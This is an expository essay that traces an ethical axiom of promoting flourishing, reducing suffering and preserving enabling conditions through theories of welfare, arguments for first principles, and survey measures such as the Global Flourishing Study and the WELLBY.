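# Promoting flourishing, reducing suffering and preserving enabling conditions: from ethical axiom to criteria for choice

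## The axiom, its terms and the steps from axiom to choice

Many ethical outlooks, religious and secular, begin from the premise that people should promote flourishing, reduce suffering and preserve the conditions that make good lives possible. This report calls this premise the axiom, and its three requirements promotion, reduction and preservation. Flourishing means having a life that goes well in its main respects, such as health, relationships and purpose, and not just one free of misery. Suffering is any experience that is bad for the one who has it, from discomfort to agony. An enabling condition is something that good lives depend on and that people can lose, such as a stable climate, working institutions or the survival of the species.

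A neighbour promotes flourishing when she gives up her Saturday mornings to teach the cello to a healthy, well-fed ten-year-old, whose life gets better although nothing was wrong with it before. A dentist reduces suffering by draining an abscess, which relieves the patient's pain without adding a new skill or friend. A farmer preserves enabling conditions by keeping back part of the grain as seed through a hungry winter, which improves nobody's life that winter but makes next year's harvest possible. Keeping the seed conflicts with reducing suffering now, since hungry children could eat it.

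The three requirements have different origins. Aristotle held that the human good, *eudaimonia* (usually translated as happiness or flourishing), lies in exercising reason well, and that it must make a life "lacking in nothing", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* recounts. Jeremy Bentham placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". On his view, suffering counts in every decision, but enough pleasure can outweigh it. Karl Popper rejected that balancing in a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, reproduced in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He saw "no symmetry" between suffering and happiness, because a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while a person who is doing well makes no similar appeal for more. (Negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering above every other aim, grew mainly out of such remarks.) The requirement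 to preserve enabling conditions is the most recent. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Hans Jonas (1973) argued that modern technology had put the whole biosphere within human power, and he proposed a new imperative: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." The United Nations' *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the commission that Gro Harlem Brundtland chaired, made a similar idea a policy goal. It defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs", with overriding priority for the essential needs of the world's poor.

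Not all of these writers would have accepted the whole axiom. Popper's remark counts against any strong duty to promote flourishing, and Jonas wanted humanity to continue whatever the balance of happiness. Some of the conflicts between the axiom's requirements were therefore present from the start.

### What an axiom does in ethics

An ethical axiom, much like an axiom in geometry, is a premise from which other judgements derive and which does not derive from a deeper premise in the same argument. For example, the judgement that a hospital ought to stock morphine follows from the requirement to reduce suffering and the fact that morphine relieves pain. If morphine did not relieve pain, the judgement would no longer follow, but the axiom would be unaffected.

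*Social Progress... A Compass*, a chapter by Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues on how to tell whether a society has improved, makes the same distinction between derivative and non-derivative values. Its example is gross domestic product per head. Economists care about GDP because more income lets people satisfy more of their preferences, which supposedly makes their lives better. If it turned out that income had risen in a particular country while welfare fell, GDP would no longer matter there. Welfare itself could not stop mattering in this way, because on this account it is the reason for looking at GDP. Calling a premise an axiom does not make it self-evident, and the arguments for accepting this one are a separate matter.

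### Welfare and one life

Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. Being good for someone is different from being good in other ways. A Vermeer painting has a kind of goodness, but nothing is good *for* the painting. A donation may be morally admirable whether or not it does the donor any good. Welfare can also be negative. Someone in unrelievable agony, for example, may have a life that is worse for them than no life at all.

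The now-standard classification divides theories of welfare into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argues for a more expansive classification. The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum is a useful addition because it shapes much of the practical work on measuring welfare.

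An invented example shows where the theories differ. Teresa grew up rich. At twenty-five she gave her inheritance to found a clinic abroad and joined a contemplative religious order. Now fifty, she fasts several days a week, sleeps badly in a cold room and has a painful hip. Her mood is steady and seldom joyful. She has close friends among the sisters, reads widely, and wants no other life.

Hedonism identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, which Bentham measured by duration and intensity. By that measure Teresa's life goes rather poorly, unless her calm counts as a large and steady pleasure. The theory is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. But if the clinic closed eight years ago and nobody told her, a hedonist must hold that her life has gone exactly as well as if the clinic had thrived. Robert Nozick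 pressed this point with his experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people whatever experiences they most valued while they lay unaware in a laboratory. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so even hedonists should cultivate a habit of valuing real achievements for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this reply seriously and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the machine.

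On a desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants. By this standard Teresa's life went very well until the clinic closed, because she wanted a clinic that worked, and not just to believe that it did. Economists adopted this view largely for the practical reason that choices, unlike pleasures, can be observed and seem to reveal preferences. One difficulty is that people can have desires they would be better off without. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but every morning creates a strong desire for more of it. Someone who takes it satisfies a great many desires but gains nothing. The usual response is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and then to count only what a person would want with full information. The second condition matters if Teresa arrived at the convent as a foundling and does not know what other lives are like.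 But full information does not resolve John Rawls's case of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Others conclude that the theory has the explanation backwards, since people want things because they think them good.

According to objective list theories, several goods, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Teresa does well on friendship and knowledge but badly on health, and she loses an achievement when the clinic closes. The usual objection is that these theories are elitist because they let an outsider declare that someone's life is going badly when that person has no complaint. One reply is to adopt a hybrid theory, in which an item on the list counts only if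 the person also enjoys or wants it. Another is that someone can hold a demanding view of what makes lives go well while denying that anyone has the right to impose it.

Sen looks at what a person is actually able to do and be. He compared two people who are equally undernourished, one because she cannot afford food and the other because he is fasting for religious reasons and could eat if he chose. Only the fasting man has the capability to be well fed, and in Sen's view that makes him better off. Teresa is like the fasting man as long as she can leave. If the abbess locks the gate and Teresa never tries it or finds out, her pleasures stay the same, and so do her satisfied desires unless she wanted the freedom to leave. But she is now able to do and be far less than before.

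Sen distrusts reported feelings because people in bad circumstances tend to adapt, wanting less and taking pleasure in small mercies. The evidence for such adaptation is strong. Richardson and colleagues report that a majority of one group of patients with chronic locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, described themselves as happy, and those who had lived with it longest were the happiest. These patients may still prefer to be well, so a theory built on considered preferences can give a different result from a happiness survey. The capability approach, for its part, requires somebody to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum proposes a universal list of ten, while Sen would leave the list to public reasoning.

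For most practical purposes, the theories disagree less than Teresa's case suggests. All four imply that a man who is hungry, ill, lonely and trapped is badly off, and official bodies use very similar lists of dimensions: consumption and housing, health, work and leisure, social relations, and the natural environment. The theories disagree about people who have adapted to hardship, people who are happily deceived, and people who choose hardship. In the axiom, "flourishing", with its health, relationships and purpose, sounds like an objective list, while "suffering" is an experience and fits hedonism best. A hedonist will see promotion and reduction as two directions on one scale, whereas a list theorist will see suffering as one bad among several and may worry about losses that nobody feels, such as Teresa's clinic.

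### What kind of value preservation claims

Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about. Wealth is a common example of instrumental value, as in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Two other roles are easy to confuse with these. A thing can be valuable as part of a larger ideal, as equality may be part of solidarity, or it can merely be evidence of value. In some countries, for example, a postcode indicates how well off someone is, but the code itself doesn't make them better off.

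Welfarism is the view that only welfare has intrinsic value. It has considerable appeal, since people who defend freedom, prosperity or the rule of law usually end up explaining how these make someone's life better. Critics look for things that have value without improving anyone's life. If a world containing only a Vermeer painting is better than an empty one, or if a wrongdoer deserves a punishment that benefits no one, then something besides welfare has value. Equality and rights are less clear counterexamples, because a welfarist can interpret concern for equality as special concern for the worse off, and many rights as protections against suffering.

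Promotion and reduction fit welfarism without strain. Preservation is open to at least three readings, and they recommend different things.

The plainest reading is that enabling conditions are means. People should protect soils, aquifers and courts because present and future lives will go badly without them. *Our Common Future* mainly takes this view. It accepts that societies will use up minerals and fossil fuels, but says these should not run out before acceptable substitutes are available. It is stricter about species, because extinction is irreversible and narrows the options of later generations. On this reading, there is no reason to regret losing something that has a perfect substitute, so losing bees would not matter if machines pollinated crops equally well and bees served no other need.

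Richardson and colleagues disagree about the bees, because they hold that the natural environment has intrinsic as well as instrumental value. They think this intrinsic value comes in degrees, so that a monkey has more than an ant. Other philosophers extend intrinsic value to all living things, or to whole species and ecosystems. These views go beyond preserving the *conditions* of good lives, because they give a reason to protect a forest even if no good life depends on it.

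Jonas took a stranger position than either, writing that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently exceeded happiness, because there can be no obligations unless human beings exist. *The Ethics of Responsibility* (Theis, 2019) traces Jonas's later book on responsibility to the question of why human beings should exist at all, which Jonas thought only metaphysics could answer. He would require humanity to continue even in a future where most lives were miserable, whereas the instrumental reading would give no reason to keep it going and the reduction requirement might give a reason against doing so.

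The axiom's wording favours the instrumental reading, because calling something a condition of good lives describes it as a means to them. Someone who thinks that wild nature or the human species matters regardless of welfare holds a further premise, and would do better to state it separately than to leave it implicit in the word "preserve". Preservation is still worth including as a means, because the loss of enabling conditions is often slow and permanent, and affects people who are not present to object.

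### Why the axiom ranks nothing by itself

Jonas noticed a gap between affirming a premise of this sort and acting on it. He wrote that people will readily accept, as a "general axiom", that there should always be a habitable world, but that treating it as a principle for deciding how to act now is quite another matter.

A small example with invented figures shows how wide the gap is. A town of 10,000 people can afford one project this year. A riverside path would raise every resident's life satisfaction by 0.1 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A pain clinic would raise it by 3 points for 200 patients, also for a year. Sealing some old wells would cut by one percentage point the chance that salt water ruins the town's aquifer for good, a loss that would cost each resident 2 points every year. The axiom favours all three projects. Counting each point for each person equally, over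 one year, gives:

- path: 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000
- clinic: 200 × 3 = 600
- wells: 0.01 × 10,000 × 2 = 200

The path scores highest, but if relief from severe pain counts double, the clinic does, with 1,200. If later years count as much as this one, the wells gain another 200 for every year the town would have gone without its aquifer. They equal the path's score at five years and reach 10,000 over fifty. The facts are the same in each case, and the axiom doesn't determine whether relief from severe pain counts double or how many years to include.

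Even when one option does better on all three requirements, the axiom can rank it first only after someone has settled what "better" means and for whom, which the axiom leaves open. Ending Teresa's fasts, for example, would be a gain to a hedonist but a loss to a desire theorist.

Those decisions fall into six steps. The order is rough, and a later step often sends people back to an earlier one.

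1. Choose measures. Someone has to interpret each requirement and pick indicators, observable quantities that stand in for it. Every indicator narrows what it stands for: a count of extinct species misses the stability of ecosystems, and two respectable measures of inequality can disagree about the same change in incomes.
2. Decide who counts: residents or foreigners, the living or the unborn, humans or other animals as well. The answer can change the measures. Richardson and colleagues suggest that one might judge living people's welfare by their preferences, future people's by a more objective standard, because nobody knows what they will want, and other animals' by pleasure and pain.
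3. Add up. Gains to some people and losses to others have to become one comparison, and a simple total is only one way of doing it. Designers of composite indices often weight every component equally for lack of a better idea, which is still a choice of weights.
4. Set priorities among the requirements when they conflict. One aim may take absolute precedence, with the others merely breaking ties, or the aims may trade off at some rate. The rate need not stay fixed. In the United States, income per head has almost tripled since 1950 while inequality has worsened, and Richardson and colleagues infer that a given gain in equality is now worth more forgone growth than it was then.
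5. Decide. This takes knowledge of causes, budgets and how people will respond, and it brings in limits on means that no score contains. Fewer infant deaths would be a better outcome, but that does not generally permit anyone to rob a rich uncle to pay for the medicine.
6. Check the result, against the welfare that the indicators stood for as well as against the indicators. A government can meet its target for the share of national income that goes to health care and leave its citizens no healthier.

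## What can justify the starting point

Checking a policy against welfare makes sense only to someone who already accepts that welfare matters. A person who doubts this, or who wants the axiom to include liberty or wild rivers as well, will ask why anyone should start from it. The axiom's defenders give four main answers: careful reflection shows it to be true, anyone who has suffered knows it, it fits best with people's other moral convictions, and people can adopt it together without proving it.

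### Self-evidence

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick set four conditions that a principle should meet before anyone trusts it as an axiom. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, and not just because it is familiar or agreeable. It must be consistent with other principles that seem self-evident. Nobody whose judgement is as reliable as one's own should deny it. Sidgwick used etiquette to show why reflection matters. People often see what is polite as immediately as they see what is right, even though politeness ultimately rests only on custom.

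When Sidgwick tested common-sense morality in this way, he found that almost everyone accepted its maxims while they were vague, but that this agreement disappeared once he made them definite enough to use. The axiom has the same weakness. Hardly anyone objects to reducing suffering, but Teresa the fasting nun objects if suffering means pain, and a hedonist objects if it means frustrated desire. The requirements also conflict, as they do over the farmer's seed grain, and Sidgwick took a conflict between ultimate rules as "absolute proof" that at least one of them needs qualification. Adding "other things being equal" to each requirement removes the contradiction but also much of the guidance. The axiom is weakest on the condition about denial, since Popper rejected any duty to promote happiness comparable to the duty to relieve suffering.

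The principles that Sidgwick thought self-evident are more abstract. Treating two people differently is justified only if their natures or circumstances differ. A later part of one's life counts as much as the present, apart from its uncertainty. One individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view... of the Universe". Sidgwick did not include keeping promises among these principles. They concern how to compare amounts of good and do not specify what is good. They therefore bear on whose welfare counts and when, but do not show that flourishing is good or suffering bad. Sidgwick also thought them too abstract to determine what to do in a particular case.

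A self-evident principle may still need defending to someone who does not find it self-evident. In *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), Sidgwick suggested connecting it to something the person already accepts. For example, a man who sees his dentist to avoid toothache next year already treats pain he is not now feeling as bad. A defender of the axiom can ask him why pain should matter less when someone else feels it.

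### Harris and the worst possible misery

Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and author, starts from experience. In *The Moral Landscape* he asks readers to imagine every conscious creature suffering as much as it can for as long as it can. Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, counts the conviction that this would be bad among the intuitions too basic to derive from anything else, such as those about logic and causality. His argument has roughly four steps:

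1. The worst possible misery for everyone is bad.
2. A change that makes everyone worse off is bad, and one that makes everyone better off is good.
3. Well-being is therefore the only thing that matters morally.
4. The well-being of the whole group is therefore the standard for judging any outcome, including one that helps some people and harms others.

The claim about universal misery holds up well. In *The Facts Fetish*, a mostly critical review of the book, the philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees that a world of maximal misery would be worse than a happy one. He finds this as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice.

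The second step is plausible but open to dispute. In *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, Mark Warren imagines a comfortable afterlife populated entirely by tyrants and murderers, and a button that would give each of them one small misery, such as a mouse biting Hitler's toe. Pressing the button would make everyone there worse off, but would not obviously make the world morally worse. Harris can reply that the urge to press it is a retributive impulse that people should outgrow. That may be right, but it requires a further argument about what people deserve.

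The third step does not follow, because misery can be the worst thing there is without being the only bad thing. Warren compares the step to a mechanic who observes that a completely rusted car is the worst possible car, concludes that all car trouble is rust, and sprays the engine with rust remover when the customer wanted the radio fixed.

Even if well-being were all that mattered, the fourth step would still fail, as a small invented example shows. Two people each have a welfare level between −10, the worst possible misery, and 10. In outcome A both are at 4. In outcome B one is at 9 and the other at 1. Now take two rules for ranking outcomes:

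- By total welfare, B wins, 10 to 8.
- By the welfare of the worse-off person, with the other person's welfare breaking ties, A wins, 4 to 1.

Under both rules, universal misery (−10 and −10) ranks last, and any change that makes both people better off is an improvement. Someone can therefore accept everything in the first two steps, care only about welfare, and still choose either A or B. Agreeing that universal misery is worst does not determine how much one person must gain to make up for another's loss.

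Critics raised this objection in an essay contest that Harris ran. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014) contains the winning essay, by Ryan Born, and a report by the judge, the philosopher Russell Blackford. Blackford asked whether condemning universal agony commits anyone to maximising total or average well-being, and whether it could produce an uncontroversial ranking of all other possible situations. Harris granted that collective well-being is a difficult question, but compared its paradoxes to Zeno's, which never stopped anyone from walking to the coffeepot. The comparison doesn't help much, because people can see that they have reached the coffeepot but have no independent way to check whether one situation is better than another.

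Harris (2011) concedes more in an earlier reply, *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*. He allows for many "peaks" of well-being, so two people who want to lead society towards different peaks may have a disagreement that nothing can resolve. He insists only that there are far more wrong answers than right ones. This is reasonable, but it does not resolve ordinary conflicts of interest.

### Coherence and adoption

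John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium, in which any belief can be revised. A person starts with moral judgements she holds with some confidence, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems less secure when they conflict. For example, someone who holds that people should reduce suffering may also be sure that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man, even to prevent a riot that would cause more suffering. She can limit the principle, or decide that her conviction about the sheriff is a useful habit and not a basic truth. On this method, the axiom is justified if it still seems right after she has worked through many such conflicts.

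Rawls thought Sidgwick had defended utilitarianism in this way. In *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, Skelton (2010) contrasts this reading with Peter Singer's, on which Sidgwick relies on self-evident propositions. One objection to the method is that a set of prejudices can also be coherent. Examining where judgements come from partly answers this objection. In *Types of Intuition* (London Review of Books), Nagel treats moral intuitions as initial evidence, but accepts that a biological or social explanation of an intuition could undermine its authority. Another objection is that two careful people who start from different judgements may reach different principles, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

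People can agree to use the axiom as a common basis for decisions even if they disagree about God, human nature and the meaning of "good". Richardson and colleagues offer their list of values in this spirit, as a compass for people who may agree that a change is an improvement while disagreeing about the final destination. They would rather include too many values than leave out an important one. But such an agreement gives people who decline to join it no reason to use the axiom.

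### Hume's gap and Moore's question

David Hume complained in 1740 that moralists pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. It was long unclear whether logic rules out this move, because the logician Arthur Prior had found apparent counterexamples. Pigden (2025) explains the puzzle in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If the either-or statement is moral, a moral conclusion has followed from a plain fact. If it isn't moral, adding the non-moral premise "tea-drinking is not common in England" leads to the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

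Russell's solution is to hold the facts fixed and vary which possible worlds count as ideal. Descriptive statements keep their truth value however the ideals vary, while the truth value of normative ones can change. She proved that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless that conclusion stays true under every such variation, as the either-or statement does when the English do drink tea. Pigden stresses that this proves little about values, since a parallel theorem rules out inferring the future from the past, and nobody concludes from it that statements about the future cannot be true.

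Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is a problem only for those who try to derive the axiom from non-moral facts. Self-evidence, reflective equilibrium and adoption all begin with an "ought". So does Harris's argument, which is why Born objected to his claim that science can determine values. Harris answered that medicine also presupposes the value of health. Born replied that medicine is inconceivable without that assumption, whereas people can and do conceive of morality without making well-being the highest good. Born's argument is stronger, because the comparison with medicine shows only that an inquiry may start from a value, not that everyone must start from well-being.

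In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore challenged definitions of "good" by observing that, whatever definition someone proposes, it always makes sense to ask whether the thing so defined is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be like asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But it is a real question, and people disagree about the answer.

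The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reports no consensus on whether the argument works. The most influential objection is that two different concepts can refer to the same property. People had the concept of water long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property. Defenders of Moore answer that "water" roughly means whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, so chemistry can discover what that is, but that the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar to discover.

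Readers can adopt the axiom without deciding which defence of it is correct, provided that nobody presents it as a definition. Harris sometimes does, as when he treats "you shouldn't lie" as synonymous with a statement about the harm that lying does to lives, reputations and trust. Someone can accept that statement and still ask whether she should lie to protect a fugitive. Harris's position is more defensible when he calls the badness of universal misery a basic intuition, since that is a substantive claim. The axiom is also a substantive claim in the other three defences.

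### Objections to the content

Critics often assume that the axiom makes flourishing and suffering the *only* things that matter. The word "only" does not appear in the axiom, so a defender can often accept their objections, but must then treat the axiom as one premise among several.

The last section introduced Nozick's experience machine as an objection to hedonism. Refusing to plug in suggests that people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not merely feel as if they do. Some refusals, though, may only show attachment to a familiar life. To check, people can imagine learning that their present life is the simulation and ask whether they would leave it for an unknown real one. Anyone who hesitates has some reason to distrust their original refusal. The axiom can accommodate whatever remains of the objection by including real achievement and real relationships in flourishing.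 Harris cannot do this, because he holds that people can coherently care only about changes that could affect someone's experience. If flourishing includes these things, a survey of feelings can't fully measure it, because people in the machine would get excellent scores without them.

**Sen's objection from liberty.** Amartya Sen argued that two outcomes can have identical welfare levels and still differ morally. In an example adapted from his, with invented numbers, a rich man has a welfare level of 9 and a poor woman has 4. A tax would bring both to 7, and so would letting her spy on him through his windows, which she would enjoy and he would hate. If only welfare levels matter, the two outcomes are equally good, but most people think the spying wrongs him in a way that the tax does not.

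Sen also proved, in 1970, that even a very modest respect for liberty can conflict with what everyone prefers. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to the libertine. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, the libertine reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

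Rewording the axiom helps with part of this. If freedom belongs to flourishing, as it does on Sen's capability approach, then a loss of freedom counts as a loss under the axiom. But enough happy spies could still outweigh it, whereas a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Richardson and colleagues therefore keep principles of action separate from values. They recognise permissions as well as prohibitions, so a country may host the Olympic Games even if the money would do more good elsewhere. A defender of the axiom who believes in rights has to add them as a separate premise about means.

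**The intrinsic value of nature.** Some people think wild nature has value regardless of welfare, and no rewording of "enabling conditions" will capture that value. The axiom's defender can accept it as a separate premise or reject it. Rejecting it still leaves reasons to protect nature, since forests and rivers matter to many people and animals. The choice makes a difference mainly where protecting nature involves a loss of welfare and little or no gain.

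**Suffering worth having.** This objection combines several claims. The simplest is that suffering can be useful, as when a violinist endures years of frustrating practice. The axiom absorbs this easily if suffering counts against an action without always being decisive. (Rewording the requirement as "reduce *needless* suffering" is riskier, since people have a long record of finding other people's suffering necessary.)

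*Suffering Is Not Useless*, a medical ethics editorial (Frush, Garland-Thomson and Tate, 2025), defends the view that a person suffers when something prevents her from flourishing. On this view, chronic pain might be an opportunity for growth, and a professor who loses some of her cognitive abilities to a brain injury might find fulfilment in deeper relationships. It also implies that people can suffer without feeling it, like an abused child who has come to regard the abuse as normal. The axiom can accommodate most of this under its existing terms. The child's unfelt harm is a failure of flourishing, and pain that someone has made part of a good life may still be bad while it lasts. But the axiom should not let observers decide that a patient's pain is good for her when she says it is not.

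The axiom cannot accommodate the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when nobody benefits. Anyone who would press Warren's button for the sake of justice must either add desert as a separate value or deny that the requirement to reduce suffering applies to the guilty.

### Who may revise the axiom

The four defences differ most in practice when somebody wants to change the axiom. Suppose a regional water authority has written the axiom into its charter, and a board member proposes an amendment to protect a remote spring for its own sake, even though pumping it would ease a drought.

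If the axiom rests on self-evidence, Ruth's considered judgement is the relevant evidence. Sidgwick held that when two people disagree and neither has more reason to suspect error in the other than in himself, both should move, for a time, to "a state of neutrality". The board could not simply outvote her and remain certain. It could ask whether she had reflected carefully, but boards tend to conclude that people who disagree with them have not.

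On Harris's account, research could change almost any belief about what makes lives go well, but Ruth's dissent would carry little weight by itself. Harris writes that homeopaths and other confused people "don't get to vote on the principles of medicine", and he sees morality the same way. He imagines a future society painlessly altering the brains of people whose preferences don't fit a flourishing civilisation, after which they would see that they had been wrong. But almost any preference would pass this test, since a suitable change to the brain could make people endorse the opposite of what they now believe.

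Under reflective equilibrium, the board would treat Ruth's conviction as evidence, along with facts about where it came from and what else it would commit her to. If she would also let a village go thirsty for the sake of a puddle, that should affect how much weight the board gives her conviction. Because no expert has the final say and no revision is final, the method suits a seminar better than a water authority that must decide during a summer shortage.

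If the axiom holds only because the board adopted it, the board may amend it by whatever procedure its members agreed on. Ruth needs votes and can offer something in exchange. But the same procedure would let a majority delete the requirement to reduce suffering. *Alignment to What?*, an essay on what AI systems should aim at, raises this objection to every standard that depends on someone's choice, because whoever controls the choice can rewrite the standard and the losers have no further standard to appeal to. The essay proposes to ground the standard in human nature instead, much as a heart ought to pump blood because of what a heart is. Moore's question applies here too, since one can still ask whether it is good to live as one's nature dictates. Nor would the proposal prevent capture, because someone has to interpret human nature, and a faction strong enough to rewrite a charter could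 also appoint the interpreters.

A more practical protection is to make some parts of the charter harder to change than others. Evidence that an indicator has stopped tracking welfare should be enough to replace it. Removing one of the three requirements should take much broader agreement, including from the people who would lose its protection.

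## Measuring flourishing

Replacing a failed indicator first requires another way to tell how people's lives are going. Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, ask about several parts of life separately, or count the things people lack. Teresa, the fasting nun, would probably score very well on the first measure, unevenly on the second and rather badly on the third.

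### Three kinds of measure

Since 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). It also asks how worthwhile their activities feel, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. The satisfaction question requires a judgement, so it fits a desire theory best, while the questions about yesterday suit hedonism. The answers can differ a lot, as when a woman with a newborn has had an exhausting and anxious day but still gives her life a 9.

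Life satisfaction questions let respondents decide what matters, but they have limits. The closure of Teresa's clinic would not change her answer, because she never heard about it. Infants and animals cannot answer. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) adds that small or brief benefits, such as a trip to the cinema, are unlikely to show up in the answers.

Multi-domain questionnaires ask separately about areas of life such as health, relationships and purpose. They suit objective list theories, since a low score for relationships lowers the total even if the person is content overall. In practice they are partly subjective, because researchers choose the list but respondents rate themselves on it. They miss anything left off the list and anything respondents misjudge about their own lives.

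Counts of deprivations come closest to the capability approach. Sabina Alkire and James Foster set out the best-known method in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011):

1. Choose indicators, set a minimum for each, and give them weights that add up to 1.
2. Add up the weights of the indicators on which a person falls below the minimum. This is the person's deprivation score.
3. Count a person as poor if the score reaches a second cutoff.
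4. Multiply the share of people who are poor by the average score among the poor.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, for example, weights health, education and living standards equally and sets the second cutoff at one third. If a household has an undernourished member (weight 1/6), cooks with dung, shares a latrine and has a dirt floor (1/18 each), its score is exactly one third and everyone in it counts as poor. If 40 of a village's 100 people are poor and their average score is 0.5, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If those 40 people then lose their electricity, the share in poverty stays at 40 per cent, but the index rises to 0.22.

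This method uses only whether each person is above or below a line, so it needs no assumption about how much a point on a scale is worth. For the same reason, it does not count anything above the line, such as cello lessons for a healthy, well-fed child. Most surveys also record what people have, not what they could have. If Teresa's fasting made her underweight, she would count as deprived in the same way as a woman who could not afford food. Sen introduced capabilities to distinguish between such cases.

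### VanderWeele's questions and the Global Flourishing Study

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the context in which the person lives. No questionnaire could cover all of that. His covers five domains that, as *Demographic Predictors of Complete Well-Being* puts it, are "nearly universally desired" and that people widely regard as ends in themselves. A sixth, financial security, is there because the others may not last without it. Each domain has two questions:

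| Domain | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole | How happy one usually feels |
| Health | Physical health | Mental health |
| Meaning | Whether one's activities are worthwhile | Whether one understands one's purpose |
| Character | Promoting good even when it is difficult | Giving up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with friendships and relationships | Whether they are as satisfying as one would like |
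| Finances | Worry about monthly living expenses | Worry about safety, food or housing |

People answer each question from 0 to 10, with 10 on the last two meaning that they never worry. The index is the plain average of all twelve answers, or of ten in the version without finances. (The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of AI models, uses similar domains and adds faith.)

Some of the questions measure less than their labels suggest. Teresa owns nothing but might score 10 on finances because the convent feeds her and she doesn't worry. People rate their own virtue on the character questions, which probably gives smug people higher scores than scrupulous ones. A welfarist may also doubt that character belongs in a measure of flourishing, since doing good can make a life more admirable without making it better for the person living it.

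The Global Flourishing Study surveys the same people every year in 22 countries and Hong Kong, using these questions and many others. The polling company Gallup recruited about 208,000 adults, mostly in 2023, in samples designed to represent each country. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53.6 per cent of them answered the third wave, ranging from 85.3 per cent in China to 12.9 per cent in Hong Kong. Those who had dropped out by the second wave were younger, less educated and more often unemployed, although their initial flourishing scores were only 0.10 points lower.

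*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first wave's results. Indonesia had the highest average flourishing score (8.10) and Japan the lowest (5.89), with the United States at 7.11. Pooled across countries, married people averaged 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. Such gaps varied widely between countries. Employed people scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed people in the United States but only 0.09 higher in Kenya, and in India single people scored higher than married people.

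VanderWeele described the newest results in Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can't buy* (December 2026). As in the first wave, Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland rank highest, and Japan and Turkey rank lowest. Richer countries tend to do better on life evaluation and financial security, but worse than middle-income countries on relationships, meaning and concern for others. Hope, optimism, good relationships and the freedom to pursue what matters most were among the strongest predictors of flourishing a year later.

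Within a country, people who are financially secure tend to report more meaning in life, but people in countries with higher GDP report less on average. VanderWeele suggests that people find meaning in providing for each other, and lose some of it when they spend their time on financial pursuits. But countries also differ in religion, language and how people answer surveys, so the comparison does not show that economic growth makes life less meaningful. The year-on-year analyses give better evidence about causes, because they follow the same people and adjust for many of their earlier circumstances. Even so, hopeful people may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* also reports that the size of these effects varies considerably between countries.

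The economist David Blanchflower argued in 2026 that many of the study's variables are "basically measuring the same thing", and questioned whether all its questions are necessary. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026) strongly disagree in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*. The first wave gives them some support, since physical health declines with age while meaning and purpose increase, and a single score would hide both trends. But answers to the different questions are correlated, especially in Hong Kong and Japan. That may be because people who do well in one respect tend to do well in others, or because some respondents give nearly the same number to every question.

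### The WELLBY and its price

A single question is easier to use when officials must compare benefits with costs. A WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 scale, for one year. In the earlier example of the town with one project to fund, the riverside path produces 1,000 WELLBYs and the pain clinic 600. The UK Treasury values each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

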